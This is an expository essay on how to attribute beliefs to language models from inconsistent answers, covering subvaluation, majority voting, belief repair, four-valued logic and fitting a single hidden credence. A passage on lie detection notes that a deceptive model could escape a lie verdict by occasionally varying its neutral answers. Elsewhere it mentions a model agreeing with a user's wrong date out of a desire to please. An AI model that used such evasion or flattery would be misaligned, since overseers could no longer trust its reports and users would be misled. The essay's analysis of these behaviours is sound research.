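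Under subvaluation, a model can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". *Heaps and Gluts* (Odrowąż-Sypniewska 1999) reports doubts about whether a word that behaves this way still means "and". But "and" works normally within each reading, and supervaluation treats "or" just as oddly, since a model can believe "p or q" without believing either p or q. Anyone who accepts that result about "or" needs a further reason to reject the one about "and".

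### Why inference from two premises fails

Logicians call the step from p and "if p then q" to q modus ponens. Under subvaluation, a model can believe both premises and not the conclusion. Suppose the record contained only these two readings, and "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false:

| Reading | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridge, not iron | True | False | False |
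| Newer bridge, not iron | False | True | False |

Under subvaluation, the model believes that the bridge opened before 1900, because the old-bridge reading supports this. It also believes that if the bridge opened before 1900 then it is iron, because the newer-bridge reading supports that conditional. Yet on both readings, the bridge isn't iron.

Hyde used this failure to answer the sorites, an ancient paradox about heaps. Suppose a model is asked in many separate chats how many grains of sand it takes to make a heap, and it gives a different minimum each time. For any number n, "if n grains make a heap, so do n − 1" is false only on a reading where n is the minimum. The model therefore believes every claim of this form. It also believes that 100,000 grains make a heap, but not that one grain does.

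However, the general claim that removing one grain never matters is false on every reading, because each reading draws a line somewhere. According to Cobreros, Rosanna Keefe objects that subvaluation therefore treats the same puzzle differently depending on whether someone states the steps together or separately. Cobreros replies that supervaluation has a matching oddity, because it accepts that some grain makes the difference without accepting this of any particular grain.

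The "if" in these examples is weak, since a false first half is enough to make the whole sentence true. Beall and Colyvan (2001) point out in *Heaps of Gluts and Hyde-ing the Sorites* that English may also have a stronger "if" that always permits modus ponens, and then the paradox would return. Jaśkowski had already defined a conditional that permits it, "if p is possible, then q". In the table above, p is possible on both readings and q is false on both, so the model does not believe this conditional and the faulty inference lacks a premise.

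Hyde's diagnosis is that the premises equivocate, using "heap" first in one sense and then in another. Odrowąż-Sypniewska replies that modus ponens is then not at fault, because nobody has really applied it. Her reply suggests noting, beside each belief in a model's record, the prompts that support it. A researcher can safely combine premises from the same reading. They can also safely combine one belief with any number of claims that are true on every reading, because the conclusion will be true on every reading where that belief is true. For example, if the model says in one chat that the bridge opened in 1885, the researcher can use simple arithmetic to attribute to it the belief that the bridge opened before 1900.

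### A contradiction inside one reading

Subvaluation allows one reading to make p true and another to make not-p true, but no single reading can do both. If one did, ordinary logic would make every other claim true on that reading as well. From p, it follows that either p is true or the moon is made of cheese. Since not-p rules out the first option, the moon is made of cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic explosive if any contradiction entails everything, and paraconsistent otherwise.

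Subvaluation is paraconsistent because p on one reading and not-p on another do not together entail every claim. But De Martin Polo points out that in Jaśkowski's 1948 system, the single statement "p and not-p" still does. If even one reading were contradictory, the model would count as believing every claim under study.

The reply about manganese, which gave both iron and cobalt, therefore cannot serve as a reading. Varzi suggests evaluating an inconsistent story through its consistent parts, and a researcher could similarly split the reply into one reading with iron and another with cobalt. The model would then count as believing each answer but not both together. However, splitting the reply discards the order of the answers. The model wrote "iron" first and then concluded that the answer was cobalt, so it may have been correcting itself.

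### One stray answer

Subvaluation attributes a belief whenever at least one admissible reading supports it, so admitting a single bad reading can produce a false attribution. For example, a model that plays a flat-earther in one story would count as believing that the earth is flat, unless the researcher had excluded role-play.

Random variation has the same effect. Suppose a model affirms p 99% of the time and denies it otherwise, independently across prompts. The chance of at least one denial in 100 prompts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so most such tests will count the model as believing both p and not-p. With 10 prompts the chance is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. More testing can only add beliefs, whereas under supervaluation it can only remove them. A model also normally gives every next token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited sampling a "no" would eventually turn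 up for any claim.

Odrowąż-Sypniewska raises a related objection to Hyde's theory, arguing that truth on some reading is far too weak to count as truth. If Jones went fishing, "Jones went to the bank" is true on one meaning of "bank", but we can't call what a speaker said true until we know which meaning they had in mind. Belief raises a similar difficulty, because an answer that appears once in a hundred chats guides very little of what a model says and does.

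The natural defence is to be stricter about which readings to admit. A researcher can exclude role-play and concessions to the user, and can use the model's most probable answer to each prompt rather than a random draw. A researcher can also require several supporting answers. If a belief needs support from at least five of 100 prompts, the chance that the 99% model is credited with the contrary belief falls from 63% to about 0.3%.

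This stricter rule also has a dual, which counts p as believed if at least 96 of the 100 prompts support it. However, a model's knowledge might appear in its answers under only one or two unusual prompts, and requiring five would miss it.

### Silence and the wrong kind of generosity

Subvaluation gives worse results when missing answers are filled in. If prompt 4 is filled in every consistent way, all four combinations of truth values for p and q are admissible, as they were under supervaluation. The model then counts as believing every claim about p and q that isn't a contradiction, including that the bridge is neither old nor iron, a claim that appears in none of its answers. Subvaluation would attribute the same beliefs to a model with no information about the bridge, while supervaluation would at least limit that model's beliefs to logical truths.

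Varzi shows how to avoid this by treating gaps and conflicts differently. Where a story leaves something out, a claim counts as true only if it is true however one fills the gap. Where the story contradicts itself, the claim need only be true on one consistent part. A researcher can apply this to each prompt, and count a claim as believed if some prompt's answers make it true however one fills in the rest. Prompt 4 then adds only logical truths, and the verdicts in the table don't change.

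The order in which we fill gaps and choose a prompt can change which beliefs we attribute to the model. Suppose the model gives conflicting answers about p, "the bridge opened before 1900", and was never asked about r, "the bridge carries a railway". Consider the claim that p is true if and only if r is true. One procedure sets r to true or false first and then looks for a supporting answer. For either value of r, some prompt gives p the same value and another gives it the opposite value, so the model both believes and disbelieves the claim. The other procedure picks a prompt first and then tries both values of r. Whatever the model answers about p, the claim is true for one value of r and false for the other, so the model neither believes nor disbelieves it.

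Varzi leaves the choice between these procedures open. Starting with a prompt is better for attributing beliefs, because starting with the gap credits the model with a view about railways that none of its answers support.

### Believing not-p without rejecting p

Some philosophers would reject subvaluation outright. Hyde and Colyvan (2008), in *Paraconsistent Vagueness*, quote Keefe on the "absurdity" of holding that a claim and its negation are often both true. This objection has less force against a rule for belief, because we can say that a model believes both p and not-p without contradicting ourselves about the bridge, just as we can report that two witnesses disagree without accepting both accounts. Lewis thought that one person could hold separate bodies of belief, which would allow for contradictory beliefs of this kind.

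A subtler worry is that believing not-p requires rejecting p, so a model that believes both would accept and reject the same claim. Hyde and Colyvan answer that asserting not-p is different from denying p. On their account, a person should deny a claim only if it is false and not also true, so someone who thinks a claim is both should assert its negation without denying the claim itself.

In the bridge record, the model believes that the bridge did not open before 1900, but it does not reject the claim that the bridge opened before 1900, because prompts 1 and 2 support that claim. It rejects only claims that are true on no reading, such as "the bridge is neither old nor iron".

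### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Beall and Colyvan quote Hyde as claiming only that subvaluation is as good a theory of vagueness as supervaluation, not that it is the right one. In *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness*, Hyde argues that they are equally conservative, but also equally objectionable and that neither is adequate. Since each rule's verdicts follow from the other's, no further answers from a model could show which is correct. A researcher has to consider which mistake would do more harm:

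| Purpose | Likely error under supervaluation | Likely error under subvaluation | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the model's word | Rejecting a good answer because of one stray denial | Trusting an answer that the next chat may contradict | Supervaluation |
| Finding out whether it holds some information | Missing what only a few prompts bring out | Mistaking a lucky guess for information | Subvaluation |
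| Accusing it of lying | Clearing a liar whose neutral answers once varied | Accusing a model that is merely inconsistent | Supervaluation |

Someone who asks a model about the dose of a medicine needs an answer that does not depend on how they phrased the question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses the consistency of a model's answers across contexts as a measure of credibility. Given a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, it scores how far a prompt entails a response as 1 minus the total probability of the worlds where the prompt is true and the response is false. A score of 1 resembles the unanimity that supervaluation requires, but a user can also accept an answer that scores 0.99, which supervaluation would reject. Neither approach protects against a model that is consistently wrong about the dose.

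Subvaluation is useful for checking whether a model still contains a piece of information. For example, a developer who has tried to remove a secret access code from a model wants to know whether any prompt can still bring it out. If one reply in a hundred contains the code, the removal has failed, even if the other ninety-nine are refusals. On subvaluation, the model has a belief about the code in this case, but on supervaluation it does not.

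Subvaluation may count a lucky guess as a belief, and the risk depends on the question. A model that answers yes or no at random has about a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a yes/no test is almost useless here. If DeepSeek-V3 guessed a birthday at random from 365 dates, it would have about a 24% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. For a random six-digit code, the chance over 100 attempts would be about one in 10,000. A researcher using subvaluation should therefore ask questions that are hard to guess and check whether correct answers come up more often than chance would explain.

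**Accusing the model of lying.** Under subvaluation, the model in the bridge record believes both p and not-p, so whichever answer it gave about the date, it would be asserting something it believes to be false. By the same reasoning, many models that Pal and colleagues tested would count as lying, because they often bet against their own stated probabilities. These inconsistencies appeared even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty.

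Supervaluation is safer for judging whether a model has lied, but a deceptive model could avoid that judgment by occasionally varying its neutral answers. A developer might therefore use subvaluation to decide which statements to investigate, and require much stronger agreement before calling any of them a lie.

Hyde and Colyvan's distinction also suggests a better definition of a lie, as an assertion of something the speaker rejects rather than something whose negation the speaker believes. A model rejects p if p is true on no reading, or equivalently if not-p is true on every reading. The two rules then agree about which statements could be lies, provided the readings come from neutral prompts and exclude the suspected statement. By this definition, neither answer about the bridge's date could be a lie on the evidence of prompts 1, 2 and 3, but telling a user that it is a steel bridge from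 the 1920s could be.

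## Majority voting, repair and four-valued logic

One stray answer can remove a belief under supervaluation or add one under subvaluation. Majority voting avoids both problems. If a model affirms a claim in 99% of chats, it will almost certainly affirm it in a majority of responses to 100 prompts, and adding prompts makes the result more reliable.

Developers already use voting to get better answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes self-consistency, in which a model reasons through a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. The method rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter. Three such voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time. But runs of one model share the same weights and often make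 the same mistakes. According to *Minority Sentinel*, Estornell and Liu proved that voting can then systematically lock in wrong answers.

Shared mistakes matter less when the aim is to find out what a model believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer in almost every chat may well believe it, and in that case a majority vote would give the right result. Voting has a different problem when the claims are logically connected.

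### A majority for an impossible bridge

Here is the vote on the first three prompts of the bridge record, where p is "the bridge opened before 1900" and q is "the bridge is built of iron":

| Prompt | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the bridge is old, it is iron, and it is not both old and iron. These three answers can't all be true, and none of the prompts produced this combination.

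*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) presents a table with exactly this pattern. Legal scholars had already found the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority finds a valid contract and a different majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds the defendant liable.

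*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averaging numbers can cause the same trouble. Suppose a model describes the bridge in one chat as having two 50-metre spans and a total length of 100 metres, and in another as having four 100-metre spans and a total length of 400 metres. Averaging gives three 75-metre spans and a total length of 250 metres, but three 75-metre spans add up to only 225 metres.

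### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer way of counting would not help. List and Pettit consider any procedure that turns several people's judgments on p, q, "p and q" and "not both p and q" into one collective set. With prompts in place of people, their conditions on the procedure are:

- **Universal domain.** It works for every possible record in which each prompt's answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
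- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which prompt produced which answers.
- **Systematicity.** The verdict on a claim depends only on the answers to that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The collective set must itself be complete (contains each claim or its negation), consistent (never contains both) and deductively closed (contains every claim under study that follows from its members). List and Pettit prove that no procedure meets all these requirements.

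The bridge record contains most of the proof. Given anonymity and systematicity, whether a claim is accepted depends only on its number of yeses. The claims p, q and "not both" each have two yeses out of three, so the procedure must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, the result is inconsistent, because p and q contradict "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", the negation of "not both". But "p and q" entails p, which it has rejected.

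The same argument works for a larger odd number of prompts after adding pairs in which one prompt yields yes to both p and q and the other yields no to both. An even number of prompts can split equally over "p and q", and the procedure must then accept either both this claim and its negation or neither.

### What a researcher could give up

A researcher who gives up **universal domain** uses majority voting only on records where it is safe. List showed that it is safe with an odd number of prompts if they can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. The majority answer on each claim is then the same as the middle prompt's answer. Prompts that differ only in how cautious they tell the model to be might produce such a record. The bridge record has no such order, because each prompt is the odd one out on some claim, so every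 prompt would have to be at one of the line's two ends. A group of people can also talk until their views converge. Instances of a model can debate too, but the debate may change the answers the researcher set out to explain.

Giving up **anonymity** means letting some prompts count more than others. A researcher might let a model's answers after long reasoning override its one-word replies. This is sensible if there is independent evidence that one setting reveals the model's beliefs better, but then that evidence already decides which answers to use, and the vote adds little.

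Without **systematicity**, a researcher can put a few basic claims to the vote and deduce the rest. The difficulty is choosing the basic claims, as the bridge record shows. Let "match" be the claim that p and q are both true or both false, which only prompt 1 supports:

| Claims put to the vote | Majority | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p, q | Yes, yes | Old and iron |
| p, match | Yes, no | Old and not iron |
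| q, match | Yes, no | Newer and iron |

The researcher can get the answers to any of the three prompts by choosing which claims to vote on. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims to treat as premises. For a model, the natural premises would be the claims from which it derives the others, but a list of answers doesn't show which claims those are. The model might have stored "Victorian iron bridge" as a single description, in which case "p and q" would be the premise.

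Giving up **completeness** means accepting gaps. A researcher could require unanimity, which for these prompts gives the same beliefs as supervaluation. A less strict option is to require a large majority. If there are k claims, counting each claim and its negation as one, requiring agreement on more than (k − 1)/k of the prompts guarantees a consistent result. Each accepted claim then conflicts with the answers to fewer than 1/k of the prompts, so the answers to at least one prompt must match all the accepted claims, and those answers are consistent. Agreement on 95 prompts out of 100 therefore guarantees consistency for up to 19 claims. The accepted claims may still entail others that fall short of the threshold.

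The remaining options are to give up consistency or deductive closure. List and Pettit reject both, because a group could hardly act on judgments that lacked either one. Their reason has less force here, since a group chooses its collective view while a researcher has to describe the model as it is. If a model usually affirmed p, usually affirmed q, and usually denied "p and q" when asked directly, the inconsistent verdict would describe its answers correctly. But in the bridge record, the researcher never asked the model about "p and q" and deduced the last column of the table from the other two.

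### Repairing a pool of answers

Another approach is to put all the answers in one pool and remove as few as possible to make it consistent. There are usually several ways to do this, and each leaves a maximal consistent subset, meaning a consistent set of answers that would become inconsistent if any other answer from the pool were added. *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises* (1970) calls a claim an inevitable consequence of the pool if it follows from all of these subsets, and a weak consequence if it follows from at least one.

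This keeps a conflict from spreading. If the model also said every time that the bridge crosses a river, that answer would be in every subset, and the conflicting answers about the date would not affect it.

For p and q themselves, the pool contains p, not-p, q and not-q. Its maximal consistent subsets are p with q, p with not-q, not-p with q, and not-p with not-q. The last describes a newer bridge that isn't iron, a combination no prompt produced. "P or q" is false there, so it is not an inevitable consequence, even though the answers to all three prompts make it true. Pooling discards the information about which answers came from the same prompt. A researcher can keep that information by putting each prompt's answers into the pool as a single claim, such as "p and not-q". The maximal consistent subsets are then the three original descriptions, and "p or q" is an inevitable consequence.

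Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, judged weak consequence too broad and inevitable consequence too narrow. As a middle way, they proposed ranking the subsets by some criterion and keeping what follows from all the preferred ones. One natural criterion for a model is to overrule as few answers as possible. If we take the bridge to be old and iron, we overrule two of the six answers to prompts 1, 2 and 3. We overrule three if we take it to be either of the other two bridges the model described, and four if we take it to be newer and not iron. By this criterion, the model would count as believing both p and q.

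### BeliefBank and its successors

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of repair to a language model called Macaw. They asked it questions about 85 animals and plants and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a dog and a bird. Overruling an answer or breaking a rule carried a penalty, and a weighted MaxSAT solver looked for the assignment of true and false with the smallest total penalty.

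For example, Macaw's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". The share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, also rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of true claims that a system affirms with the share of its affirmed claims that are true.

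Part of this success came from Macaw affirming too many claims, a mistake that rules about what excludes what are well suited to correct. Macaw affirmed about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it affirmed were true. For example, it affirmed that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver also introduced errors. Macaw had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak rules, about having tails and catching mice, outweighed a strong one.

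Later systems depended less on rules written by people. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), ConCoRD (2022) used a second model to detect contradictions between candidate answers. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that has the model explain each candidate answer and then checks whether the model also affirms the explanation and the inference from it. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), when a solver finds a contradiction, the model proposes a small revision, such as weakening its latest answer or withdrawing an earlier one.

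Repair works best when most of the answers are right. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on simple relations among 11 to 51 objects, and none was completely consistent. Its repair methods could recover the true relations when errors were rare. When errors are common, the smallest repair may keep false answers that happen to be consistent with each other.

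### Four values

Voting and repair try to remove conflict, but the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a way to record it in his 1977 essay "How a Computer Should Think". A computer may receive information from sources that disagree or leave things out, so Belnap gave each claim one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told that the claim is true, told that it is false, told both, or told neither.

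The rules for compound claims, which *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out, follow from treating support for truth and support for falsity separately. "Not" swaps the two. "A and B" has support for truth if both parts do, and support for falsity if at least one part does. "Or" works the other way round. Let r be "the bridge carries a railway", which nobody asked about:

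| Claim | Support for truth | Support for falsity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| q | Yes | Yes | Both |
| r | No | No | Neither |
| p and r | No | Yes | False |
| p or q | Yes | Yes | Both |
| p and not-p | Yes | Yes | Both |

Unlike supervaluation, four-valued logic distinguishes conflicting answers from missing ones. Prompt 4 produced no answer, so it changes nothing. "p and r" is simply false, even though neither p nor r is, because prompt 3 counts against p and nothing in the record supports r.

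The last two rows show the main weakness. Every prompt supports "p or q" and none supports "p and not-p", yet both claims get the same value. The rules compute a compound claim's value only from the values of its parts, so the result doesn't reflect which answers occurred together. A researcher can limit this problem by using the four values only for claims the model was asked about directly.

Like supervaluation and subvaluation, this logic ignores how many answers support a claim. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) replaces the four values with continuous scores, which allow degrees of conflict and of ignorance. It obtains these scores by prompting the model for them.

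### Asking for support and refutation separately

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a reasoning program that uses a relative of Belnap's logic. To evaluate a simple claim, the program sends the model two requests, one to verify the claim and one to refute it. It makes each request three times and takes the majority answer. If the model can verify the claim but not refute it, the program records the claim as true. If the model can do both or neither, the program records which.

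In the extended version, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) tested six models from May 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. They took 400 questions with proposed answers from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were correct. For comparison, they also asked the models simply whether each answer was true or false.

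Asking twice raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, by about 6 points. But it gave a definite verdict on only a little over half of the items, while asking once gave one on nearly all of them. Macro-F1 counted only items with a definite verdict, so the two scores cover different items, and any method that skipped the hardest items would score higher. A fairer test would also let the single-question method skip the items on which the model was least confident.

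The skipped items do seem to have been hard. On GPQA, the three larger models scored 63.3 with the single question, and 69.9 with two questions on the 58.9% of items that these settled. If these scores are close to plain accuracy, and the single question did equally well on the settled items, it was right on only about 54% of the rest, barely better than guessing.

"Both" accounted for about 30% of verdicts, while "neither" accounted for 11% in the larger models and 20% in the smaller ones. Allen and colleagues take "both" to show a real contradiction in what the model knows, which no rewording of the claim could remove. But their prompts could also have produced this verdict. The longer request to verify told the model that its goal was "not to find fault", and the longer request to refute told it to build a case against the answer. A model following these instructions could do both without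 having conflicting beliefs. On GPQA, all six models gave more definite verdicts when short prompts left out these instructions. The short prompts also left out the step-by-step analysis, so the instructions may not be the whole reason, but many of the conflicts clearly depended on how the researchers asked.

Some models may also tend to answer yes regardless of the question. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a test in which Llama 2 70B agreed that an albatross is an organism and also that it is not. With one set of prompts on SimpleQA, GPT models produced "both" 59% of the time and almost never "neither", while Claude models produced "both" about 20% of the time and "neither" about 30%. These differences could reflect how the models respond to requests as much as what they know.

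"Neither" also has several causes. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model had information about the Norse and indigenous peoples, and the difficulty was with the word "discovered".

### Whose beliefs are these?

Each of these methods produces a list of verdicts, but the list may describe the researcher's procedure better than it describes the model. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) distinguishes beliefs *of* a model from knowledge *in* it. A conclusion that a solver can extract from a model's answers may be in the model, in some sense, without being a belief of the model.

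Kassner and colleagues credit the beliefs in BeliefBank to the "overall system", which consists of Macaw, the stored answers and the solver. That is reasonable if the stored beliefs guide the system's answers. They are not beliefs of Macaw's weights, which never changed. Without the store, Macaw would presumably answer again that pines are vertebrates. One version of the system added stored beliefs to the prompt. Macaw had wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. In that case, the instance used a claim in its context. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) goes further and trains the consistency into the weights, so the improved answers come from the model alone.

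Belnap's four values belong even more clearly to the observer. They describe what a computer has been told, and in Allen and colleagues' design the language model supplies that information. The value "both" is therefore a state of the reasoning program that receives it. The program also permanently stores its first verdict on each claim, so the verdict stays the same even if the model's answers change. In one demonstration, the program started with 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as that drugs like Valium are not addictive. It derived 712 more statements and found 92 conflicts. The conflicts were between the rules and GPT-4o's answers, so they are not evidence that GPT-4o had contradictory beliefs about Valium.

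A verdict is more than a summary if it helps predict what the model will do next. Under the repair that overrules the fewest answers, the model believes that the bridge is old and made of iron. If that is right, the model should usually describe it that way when asked in a new chat. If it does so only one time in three, as in the original record, the verdict is the researcher's summary rather than a belief of the model.

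## Fitting a single set of beliefs to everything the model says and does

According to interpretationism, the test of whether a model has a belief is whether attributing that belief helps predict what the model says and does. Two conflicting answers don't by themselves prevent us from attributing beliefs to the model, because a single set of beliefs and desires might explain both.

### Explaining a conflict by a desire or a mistake

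Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each wrote a paper called "Radical Interpretation". Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that would give Karl good reasons for what he does, and that someone with his experience could sensibly have.

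Suppose a model says in 30 fresh chats that a bridge opened in 1885, but in another chat it agrees when the user remarks that the bridge must date from the 1920s. Supervaluation over all 31 chats would leave a gap. An interpretationist can attribute to the model a steady belief in 1885 and a desire to please the user. If that is right, the model should also agree with a user who suggests the 1940s, and it should return to 1885 when it fills in a timeline that the user hasn't commented on. If it writes "1920s" in the timeline too, the user's remark more likely changed its belief.

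An interpreter can likewise explain a conflict between answers as a mistake, provided that the explanation also predicts something. If a model gives a wrong date only when it has to convert from another calendar and answer in a single word, the interpreter can attribute the error to the arithmetic, and should expect it to disappear when the model can write out the steps.

Any answer can be explained by some desire, even if it is only the desire to give that answer. Goldstein and Lederman's definition of interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder take as their starting point, guards against this problem by requiring the attributed beliefs and desires to predict the system's actions, assuming the system is rational. A desire invented to explain one answer does not meet this requirement, because it predicts none of the system's other actions.

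### When interpretations tie

Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. It might have a credence of 0.25 that the patient is ill and treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless test. It might instead have a credence of 0.12 and treat a missed illness as nine times as bad. Both interpretations explain the recommendation, so distinguishing them requires more evidence than this one decision. For example, if the prompt specifies how bad each error is, and the model follows it, only the credence is left to infer.

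The best case for a unique interpretation comes from a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Keeling and Street summarize. It applies to agents whose preferences obey certain axioms. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If an agent obeys all the axioms, exactly one set of credences is consistent with the agent maximizing expected utility. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

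Real agents break the axioms, so no interpretation fits them perfectly and several may fit about equally well. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein mentions Lewis's later suggestion to choose the most natural credences and utilities that approximately match the agent's choices. For example, "the bridge opened before 1900" is a more natural belief to attribute than "the bridge opened before 1900 if the user writes in English, and later otherwise."

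Lewis thought that if two interpretations both fitted perfectly under all these constraints, we must have missed another one. Davidson accepted that ties could remain and compared them to giving the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. His comparison works when the interpretations differ only in how they describe the same beliefs, but not for the travel assistant that never recommends a certain restaurant, because believing the restaurant is closed is different from believing it is bad. In that case, an interpreter can safely attribute only what the tied interpretations agree on.

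### One hidden credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder made this approach precise for yes-or-no questions. They assumed that a model has one hidden credence, z, about each case, and that everything it says about the case depends only on z and chance. If the assumption is good, it should be possible to estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a profile of a real patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read the transcript of a game between other language models and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read about a survey experiment and predicted which of two groups would give the higher average response.

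They gave nine models 16 prompts about every case, at a temperature of 1:

- Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely".
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions.

The last twelve were four sets of three equivalent prompts. In one set, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, another told it to treat a missed case as four times as costly as a needless test, and the third told it to consider a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who maximizes expected value should say yes to all three if their credence that the patient is ill is above 20%, and no if it is below. In general, if r is the cost ratio or the payoff, the threshold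 is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Two equations connect z to the answers. For the stated probability,

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This means that the numbers a model states scatter around z, and φ controls how widely. If z is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points when φ is 20 and about 3 when φ is 200. For a yes/no decision,

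log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above zero.

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because β is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper. "Yes" becomes more likely than "no" when the log-odds of z passes −α/β, so this is the threshold the model uses, whatever threshold the prompt specified. A similar equation covers the answers with five categories.

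The equations need to be this simple because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behavior if the rules for decoding it were flexible enough. They also assumed that the answers are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common.

For each model and domain, they used about 64% of the cases to estimate α, β, φ and how z varies between cases, and another 16% to decide when to stop fitting. They tested the predictions on the remaining 20%.

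### A small example

Suppose an observer knows that a model's credence about a patient is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and considers these equally likely. Let β be 2, and suppose that the model uses the thresholds stated in the prompts. The decision equation gives the chance that it will recommend a test at each threshold:

| Hidden credence | 10% threshold | 20% threshold | 33.3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
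| 0.1 | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 94% | 80% |

The model recommends a test at the 20% threshold and advises against one at 33.3%. If its credence is 0.2, the chance that it gives both answers is 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40. The chance is about 0.16 for a credence of 0.1 and 0.19 for a credence of 0.5. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the observer's new probabilities of 54% for a credence of 0.2, 21% for 0.1 and 25% for 0.5.

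The observer can now predict an answer that the model hasn't given yet. At the 10% threshold, it should recommend a test with a probability of

0.21 × 50% + 0.54 × 84% + 0.25 × 99%, or about 80%.

Now suppose the model advises against a test at 10%, although it recommended one at 20%. These answers conflict, because anyone whose credence is above 20% also has a credence above 10%. With β at 2, no value of z makes this pair more than about 9% likely. One such pair could be chance, but if a model produced many, the fitting would have to lower β until the decisions depended little on the credence, and the predictions would be poor.

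### How well one number predicted the rest

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder used a model's three reports of likelihood to predict its 13 decisions, and used the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models did much worse. These figures leave out cases with an unreadable output, most of which came from a few of the weaker models.

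A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of prompt left out of the fitting. For example, Smolin and Wilder estimated the equations from thresholds and error costs and then predicted the bets. They also fitted the equations to two domains and predicted answers in the third. For the best models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order. An observer who had learned only that answers to one prompt correlate with answers to another could not have made these predictions.

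They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but this hardly improved the predictions for any model. A second number should have helped if a model had one credence that guided its reports and an unrelated one that guided its choices. The weaker models' inconsistencies therefore look more like noise than like two competing sets of beliefs, at least on these tasks.

If z captures what a model believes about a case, the model's decisions shouldn't contain further information about the truth. Suppose a model seems to have a credence of 0.2 that each of a hundred patients is ill, but recommends tests mainly for those who are. It must then be using information that z leaves out. Smolin and Wilder measured this leakage and found that it averaged less than 5%, in relative terms, for highly capable models.

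For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. A researcher who wants such a model's credence about a case can therefore usually ask for it once. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

### Framing effects in weaker models

Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. These answers conflict if the model's goal is to maximize its winnings, but not if it is risk-averse, or if it has a steady credence and misreads the odds.

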